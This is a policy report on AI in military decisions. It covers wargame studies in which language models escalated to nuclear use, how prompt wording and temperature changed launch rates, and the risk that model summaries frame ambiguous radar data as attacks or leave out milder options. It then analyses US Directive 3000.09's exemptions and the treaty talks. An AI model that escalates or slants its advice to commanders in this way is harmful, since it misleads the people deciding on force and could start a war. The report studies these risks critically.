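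People also escalate in wargames. In 1983, a large Pentagon wargame called Proud Prophet ended in a simulated all-out nuclear war. But the political scientist Reid Pauly, who examined records of American wargames from the Cold War, found that officials were mostly reluctant to use nuclear weapons even in a game. Human players also know they are playing a game, so their choices are an uncertain guide to what they would do in a war.

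Even if people and models escalated equally often, officers who all consulted the same model could all receive the same bad advice.

### Reducing escalation with better instructions

Engineers can measure a model's tendency to escalate and try to reduce it. Elbaum and Panter reran part of Rivera and colleagues' wargame with a small model, Mistral 7B, and changed the model's settings and instructions. They scored each day's actions for escalation, with peace talks lowering the score and nuclear attacks raising it most.

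| Change | Average score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None, temperature 1 | 6.37 | – |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Instruction to weigh goals against risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Instruction to consider ways to de-escalate | 2.76 | 57% |

Without any changes, the model took about six nuclear actions in ten runs of the game. When instructed to consider de-escalation, it took none. This large improvement took very little effort, and Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature.

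That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The experiments tested one model in a scenario that began without a war, with only ten runs of each version. They measured escalation but not whether a nation achieved its aims, so a nation that always gave in would score very well. An instruction to avoid escalation could also lead a model to describe a real attack too mildly.

The same sort of instruction can have the opposite effect on another model. When Touchent told Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write out all its analysis in English, the model's launch rate in a game it was already winning rose from 40 to 93 per cent. When the instruction specified Japanese instead, the rate was 37 per cent. An armed force would therefore have to test each instruction on the exact model it planned to use, and retest it after every update.

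### From playing a leader to advising a missile defence

These models played national leaders or chose from lists of policies, and shooting down a missile was not an option. How readily a model threatens nuclear war may have little to do with how well it matches interceptors to missiles or avoids decoys. The results therefore provide almost no evidence of how well a language model would carry out the steps of an interception.

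The simulations are more relevant to the advice people would receive around an interception. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but Jensen and colleagues point out that models may shape the assessments and options those humans receive.

Suppose radars detect three rockets leaving a North Korean test site during a military exercise. The tracks are still too short to show whether the rockets are heading for the sea or for Japan. A model has to summarise the sensor readings and recent intelligence in two sentences for a commander. It might write that three rockets of unknown purpose have left a site that North Korea used for tests twice this month, or that North Korea has launched a salvo in the direction of Japan. Neither description is false, but the second makes an attack seem much more likely.

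The commander might order an interception after reading either summary. The greater danger comes afterwards, because someone who believes an attack has begun is more likely to bomb the launch site or put nuclear forces on alert. Stanislav Petrov could doubt the Soviet alarm of 1983 because he knew how many missiles had supposedly been launched, and a summary could leave out that kind of detail.

The accidents in Payne's simulations are the closest evidence that a model might make this mistake, since his models interpreted unintended escalation as deliberate. But his prompts had already described one of the leaders as erratic and prone to dramatic gestures. A model summarising radar data might make the mistake less often, but no study described here has tested this.

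A model could also escalate a crisis by leaving milder options off the list it gives the commander, and a ranking of battle plans can do the same. The benchmark's list left out requesting more information, consulting allies and sending a private signal, which may be the best responses to an unclear launch.

Asking the model repeatedly would not necessarily solve this. If each draft has a one-in-five chance of including a nuclear threat, a staff that collects five drafts has a 67 per cent chance of seeing at least one. If the staff then gives the commander every distinct option, the threat will look as well supported as an option that appeared in all five drafts. The staff should at least record how often each option came up.

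Missile defence also involves the kind of pressure that changed GPT-5.2's behaviour in Payne's games, because a prompt about an incoming missile will usually include a deadline and a terrible loss if nobody acts. A readiness to act may be exactly what interception requires, but it becomes dangerous if the same conversation then turns to retaliation. A separate model with a fresh prompt would be a safer source of retaliation options.

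Researchers could test the risk much more directly than they have so far. They could give a model the sensor records of past missile tests and satellite launches and count how often its summary suggests an attack. They could repeat each case with a different country's name on the launch site, and add simulated attacks to check whether the model plays those down. They could also have one group of officers read the model's summaries and another read the original records, then compare the two groups' decisions.

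## The US rule on autonomous weapons and its exception for urgent defence

The Pentagon's main rule on weapons that pick their own targets is Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. It is an internal order, so the Pentagon can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* made this point about the 2012 version, and it is also true of the 2023 version.

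### What the directive requires

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets "without further intervention by an operator". A weapon that an operator can stop is still autonomous if it picks its own targets. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only the individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Such a group can be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not all tanks of a certain model.

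These definitions do not depend on whether a system uses AI. The Phalanx gun follows fixed rules but is autonomous in its automatic mode. A frontier model that proposes targets to an officer is not an autonomous weapon.

Both kinds of weapon must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the directive does not define "appropriate". Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised both versions of the directive for this. A single fixed level would be hard to set for both a ship's gun that has seconds to hit a missile and a drone that has hours to find a truck. But the vagueness lets the Pentagon judge whether its own weapons comply.

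The directive requires tests to give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon works against an enemy who adapts to it, and that it finishes an engagement within the time and area its commander intended. A weapon that can't do this must stop or ask the operator. Its display must give trained operators clear feedback on its status, and engineers must test it again after changing its software. The directive counts jamming, decoys and human error as causes of failure, so the Pentagon could not dismiss an accident like the Tornado shootdown as the crew's fault alone. It sets no maximum error rate or minimum threshold for reliability, though it tells the under secretary for research and engineering to oversee work on such thresholds.

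An autonomous weapon also needs approval from three senior officials, once before formal development and again before troops receive it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering the first time and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment the second time. Emil Michael, who argued with Anthropic over the 90-second missile, is the under secretary for research and engineering.

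The deputy secretary can waive this review "in cases of urgent military need". The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic criticises the waiver and says there is little transparency. As worded, the waiver removes only the review, so the weapon would still need testing, but senior officials use the review to check that the testing was good enough.

### No confirmed revision in 2026

President Trump ordered an update to the directive on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War 90 days, until 3 September, to complete it and called for a review every year. There is no confirmed public report of a new version, so the 2023 text remains the best guide. The Pentagon may have revised the directive without announcing it. In April it made an unannounced change to its separate doctrine on choosing targets, according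 to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*.

Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth that a hasty update could endanger American troops and allies if it shortened testing or limited operators' judgment. Senator Gallego's office (2026) lists his questions, including how the new version would prevent friendly fire and whether enemies might cause an accident with an autonomous weapon so that the United States would lose its bases abroad. For example, an enemy that tricked a base's laser into shooting down one of the host country's helicopters might do more damage than it could with its drones.

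### The terms of the exemption

The directive exempts several kinds of weapon from the senior review. The exemption that matters most for missile defence applies only to weapons that meet all five of its conditions.

| Words in the directive | What they require |
|---|---|
| "Operator-supervised" | A person can end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable |
| "Materiel targets" | The weapon selects equipment, not people |
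| "Local defense" | No definition |
| "Attempted time-critical or saturation attacks" | An attack that leaves little time, or involves very many weapons |
| "Installations with personnel" or "platforms with onboard personnel" | A fixed site with people in it, or a crewed ship, aircraft or vehicle |

The weapon doesn't have to be at the base it protects, because the text includes "networked defense" from elsewhere.

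The exemption waives only the senior review. The requirements for human judgment, testing and a legal review still apply, and officials have to record why they think the exemption covers a particular weapon.

### A laser defending a base

The laser in Michael's scenario fits the exemption almost perfectly, because it selects only drones and defends a base full of soldiers against hundreds of them. But a person must supervise it. If the laser needs five seconds to destroy each target, the operator has less than five seconds to notice that it has chosen a friendly helicopter from among several hundred objects and to stop it. Lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether being able to switch the laser off under these conditions counts as supervision.

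They could also disagree about a crewed aircraft, because the aircraft is equipment but its pilot is not, and the directive leaves the definition of "materiel" to a separate military dictionary. The exemption covers attempted attacks, so it may not apply to drones that only watch a base, as those over Langley may have done. It would almost certainly not cover bombing the truck that launched the drones, since the truck is not an incoming attack.

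A laser that skips the senior review may now also pass quickly through the ordinary checks. In September 2026 Hegseth called for legal reviews of counter-drone weapons to take no more than ten days once lawyers have the necessary information, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. He also allowed interim approvals when tests indicate low or manageable risk, and told commanders to weigh the risk of delay. Delay can be dangerous, as the soldiers at Tower 22 had no weapon that could shoot down the drone. But faster reviews make a friendly helicopter's safety depend more on how realistic the tests were.

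### An interceptor in orbit

A missile is materiel, and an attack that leaves 30 seconds to decide is time-critical. Supervision is also more feasible than it sounds, because an interceptor 280 kilometres away takes about 90 seconds to reach its target. An operator who had no time to approve the launch could still call off the interception as better tracking data arrived, wasting one interceptor. The interceptor would need a way to steer aside and a radio link that lasted throughout the flight.

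The "local defense" condition is much harder to satisfy. Destroying a rocket over China to protect Seattle stretches the ordinary meaning of "local", although a Pentagon lawyer could argue that the networked clause allows the weapon to be anywhere, including in orbit. A city is also not obviously an "installation with personnel", and while the missile's engine is burning, nobody may know whether it is heading for a base, a city or the sea. The better reading is that orbital interceptors need the senior review.

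The review also applies to weapons that have both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes, so keeping a person in the loop during peacetime would not avoid it. Golden Dome's planned range of settings, up to full automation, would therefore trigger it. The review would not delay a response in battle because it happens long before. Officials might have to repeat it if the Pentagon extended the system from North Korean missiles to Russian ones, since a substantial change in the intended targets or the enemy's expected countermeasures requires new approval.

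### A swarm sent to attack

A swarm sent to destroy something does not count as local defence. Whether it needs the senior review depends mainly on who selects the targets. In the Swarm Forge experiment, the contractor said a human operator had designated the three mock tanks. A fielded version that worked this way would be semi-autonomous and exempt from the review. If the leader drone chose the targets, the system would be autonomous and need approval.

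Many real orders would fall in between. Suppose an operator sees six trucks at a crossroads and sends ten drones to destroy "the vehicles at the crossroads". The six trucks are a specific target group. If a bus arrives before the drones do, the order's wording covers it even though the operator has not selected it. The directive would require the swarm to stay within the commander's intentions, but that is difficult to program.

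Just Security notes that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously, and only doctrine and policy make them semi-autonomous. The directive allows this because it exempts semi-autonomous weapons from review if they have no mode "intended" to operate autonomously. A swarm able to choose its own targets might therefore avoid review if the Pentagon did not intend to use that ability. Commanders must still get approval before using an exempt weapon in a way that requires it, but during a battle they might be able to switch to such a use by changing a single setting on a screen.

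Another exemption could help an attacking swarm. It covers supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles by engaging materiel targets, and it doesn't include the words "local", "time-critical" or "saturation". On a generous reading, drones on their way to bomb a truck could destroy an air-defence radar that had detected them, without anybody selecting it. A stricter lawyer would say that drones flying into enemy territory to attack are not defending themselves. If jamming cut the link to the swarm, the exemption would not apply, because the swarm would no longer be supervised.

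### A language model that only plans or advises

The directive covers only weapon systems. It therefore does not apply to a model that writes training scenarios or, almost certainly, to one that drafts courses of action for a general.

The boundary is less clear when the model's output goes straight into a weapon. Under the directive, a semi-autonomous weapon may alert an operator to possible targets and rank the selected ones. If a language model ranked incoming drones inside the laser's own software, the testing rules would apply to it. If the same model ran on a laptop in the command post and an officer typed its ranking into the laser, a lawyer could argue that it was an advisory tool rather than part of the weapon.

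A language model built into a weapon would have particular trouble meeting the directive's requirement for technology that the relevant staff can audit and explain. Logs of the model's inputs and outputs might be enough for an audit, but they would not explain its answers.

The directive does little to address the risks of a model that is not part of a weapon. Such a model could omit the option of waiting from a list, or describe three test rockets as a salvo aimed at Japan. Either mistake could do more harm than a badly aimed laser. But an officer would make the final decision, so the weapon that carried it out would not be autonomous. The White House memorandum may fill part of this gap by ordering standard methods for testing AI across national security, although officials will publish them only "where appropriate".

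### Why automated defence is easier to accept

Many people who oppose autonomous attacks accept a gun that shoots down missiles by itself. A correct shot kills nobody, as with Golden Dome, and missiles have a fairly distinctive speed and path. The gun protects a small area, and the crew switches it to automatic for a limited time. The people it protects could die if it had to wait for approval. Anthropic's offer to exempt missile defence from its contract limits fits this reasoning.

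The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, wants a ban on autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably or directly target people, and restrictions on the others, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). A well-tested autonomous gun that fires only at missiles would probably avoid the ban but face the restrictions.

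The distinction between defensive and offensive systems weakens when the same software can do both jobs. The formula that assigns interceptors to incoming drones can also assign attack drones to trucks. An engineer would replace the damage each incoming drone could do with the military value of destroying each truck, enter new hit probabilities and run the same program. Interceptor drones that work by ramming their targets could also ram trucks. The system was defensive because of its list of permitted targets and a boundary on a map, and a software update could quickly change both.

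On paper, the directive handles this sensibly by exempting particular uses of a weapon instead of the weapon itself. Drones that defend a base under the exemption would need senior approval before anyone used them to hunt trucks. But a neighbouring country can't inspect the drones' target list, so it may mistake a thousand defensive drones near its border for attack drones. In a war, commanders who already had the drones would also be tempted to ask for the urgent-need waiver.

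Even defensive weapons can kill people, as the Patriot missile system did in 2003, so the case for automating them is much stronger over empty sea than near an airport.

### Rules on human control, and the argument from rivals

Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people or that humans can't meaningfully control, and to restrict the rest, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). But "meaningful" is no clearer than the US rule's "appropriate". If it meant that a person had to approve every shot, the sleeping base would be nearly defenceless, and approval alone did not save the Tornado. Supporters can reply convincingly that people also control a weapon by limiting where, when and at what it may fire. By that standard, a well-limited automatic defence could count as meaningfully controlled,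 and the dispute would be about how strict the limits should be.

Other campaigners focus more on banning specific systems by treaty. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint statement with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, calls for one year of negotiations on a protocol that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate others. The hardest problem for such a ban is checking compliance. A drone that needs human approval to attack may look identical to one that doesn't, so a government could sign the treaty and keep the banned weapon while honest governments gave it up. A ban on targeting people would still be worth having, because it would give officers and engineers a clear reason to refuse such work and would restrict missile defence very little.

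The directive reflects the view that existing law is enough if the Pentagon tests weapons well and reviews their legality. The law of war already requires armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm and take feasible precautions, whatever software they use. This approach can adapt to a new weapon faster than a treaty can. But it relies on the Pentagon to carry out the testing and review, and recent evidence on whether it does so is not reassuring.

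In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of officials on ten of the Pentagon's 300 or more AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that officials on four of the projects said their requirements did not match the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI. Officials on three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment. The division that helps teach these principles had filled three of its ten posts by February. Ten projects are too few to show how common these problems are, and some were at an early stage. The principles come from a memo that carries less force than the directive. But the directive requires monitoring too, so it is a bad sign that some officials did not know whether it would happen.

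Others argue that the United States must be free to automate because its rivals will, an argument the Congressional Research Service (2026) records alongside growing calls for regulation or a ban. The White House memorandum accuses competitors of using autonomous technology "with little regard for appropriate human oversight", though it also promises rigorous US oversight. The April targeting doctrine goes further, warning that enemy advances "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". When Bloomberg asked about the doctrine, a Pentagon official said that the department's AI does not "autonomously select or strike targets". That may be true only because weapons such as the Phalanx follow fixed rules and don't count as AI.

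Some evidence suggests that rivals are moving in this direction. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026) cites a New York Times investigation that found operators had directed the drone to the station and its software had then picked the object to hit, apparently some propane tanks. The strike shows that such weapons are in use and that having a human choose the area does little to protect civilians there.

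Competition with rivals is a better argument for faster defence than for autonomous attack. If China builds faster missiles, American ships need defences that react faster, which the exemption already allows. An attack on a truck can usually wait a few minutes for a person to look. The argument for autonomous attack is strongest when an enemy jams the radio links, because drones that need permission might have to turn back while the enemy's drones continue. Requiring a person to select each target would then lead to more deaths on the American side. Supporters of stricter control should admit this and argue that the control is still justified.

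### The UN talks of November 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The convention's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Anews reports that a group of government experts will instead spend two years drawing up an instrument and will recommend whether it should be legally binding. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had wanted a binding treaty finished by the end of 2026.

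Nearly 100 of the convention's 128 member states wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). The convention works by consensus, so any of the three could have blocked the rules. A month earlier, 163 states had supported negotiations in a committee of the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto.

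The outcome was still a small advance. The experts had already agreed on the elements of a possible instrument, and now have to draft a text from them. But even a binding protocol would apply only to states that joined it, and some of the states most likely to use these weapons oppose it.

### Nuclear pledges

Seven nuclear-armed states have pledged human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but their pledges differ. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised to keep humans in control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" those decisions. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed human control over the decision itself. Only the 2022 wording arguably covers a language model that summarises radar data for a president.

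Neither pledge covers conventional interceptors. An automated missile defence could shoot down a Chinese rocket carrying a satellite without breaking either pledge, and human leaders would then have to decide whether to start a nuclear war over it. The pledges are also political promises, so a later government can abandon them without breaking a treaty.

### Proposals in Congress

Congress could put limits into law that the Pentagon could not change on its own. A Senate panel approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons in 2026 (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). According to the same article, Hegseth's January order on "any lawful use" implied that the Pentagon would reassess its earlier restraints.

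The Senate Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence act would also authorise a new command for robotic and autonomous systems, similar to the one Hegseth wants. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* explains that this clause, section 917, would give the command its own budget line, its own career fields and the authority to run operational tests. Only the Senate's version contains the clause, so it may not survive negotiations with the House. The president could create a command under existing law, but some of the budget and purchasing powers Hegseth wants may require legislation.

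The power to run tests needs the most attention in section 917, because the command would be judging equipment it was eager to use. Directive 3000.09 already makes the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation responsible for setting realistic test standards. Congress could require the Director's approval before the command fields an autonomous weapon, and could apply that requirement to the exempt defensive systems too.
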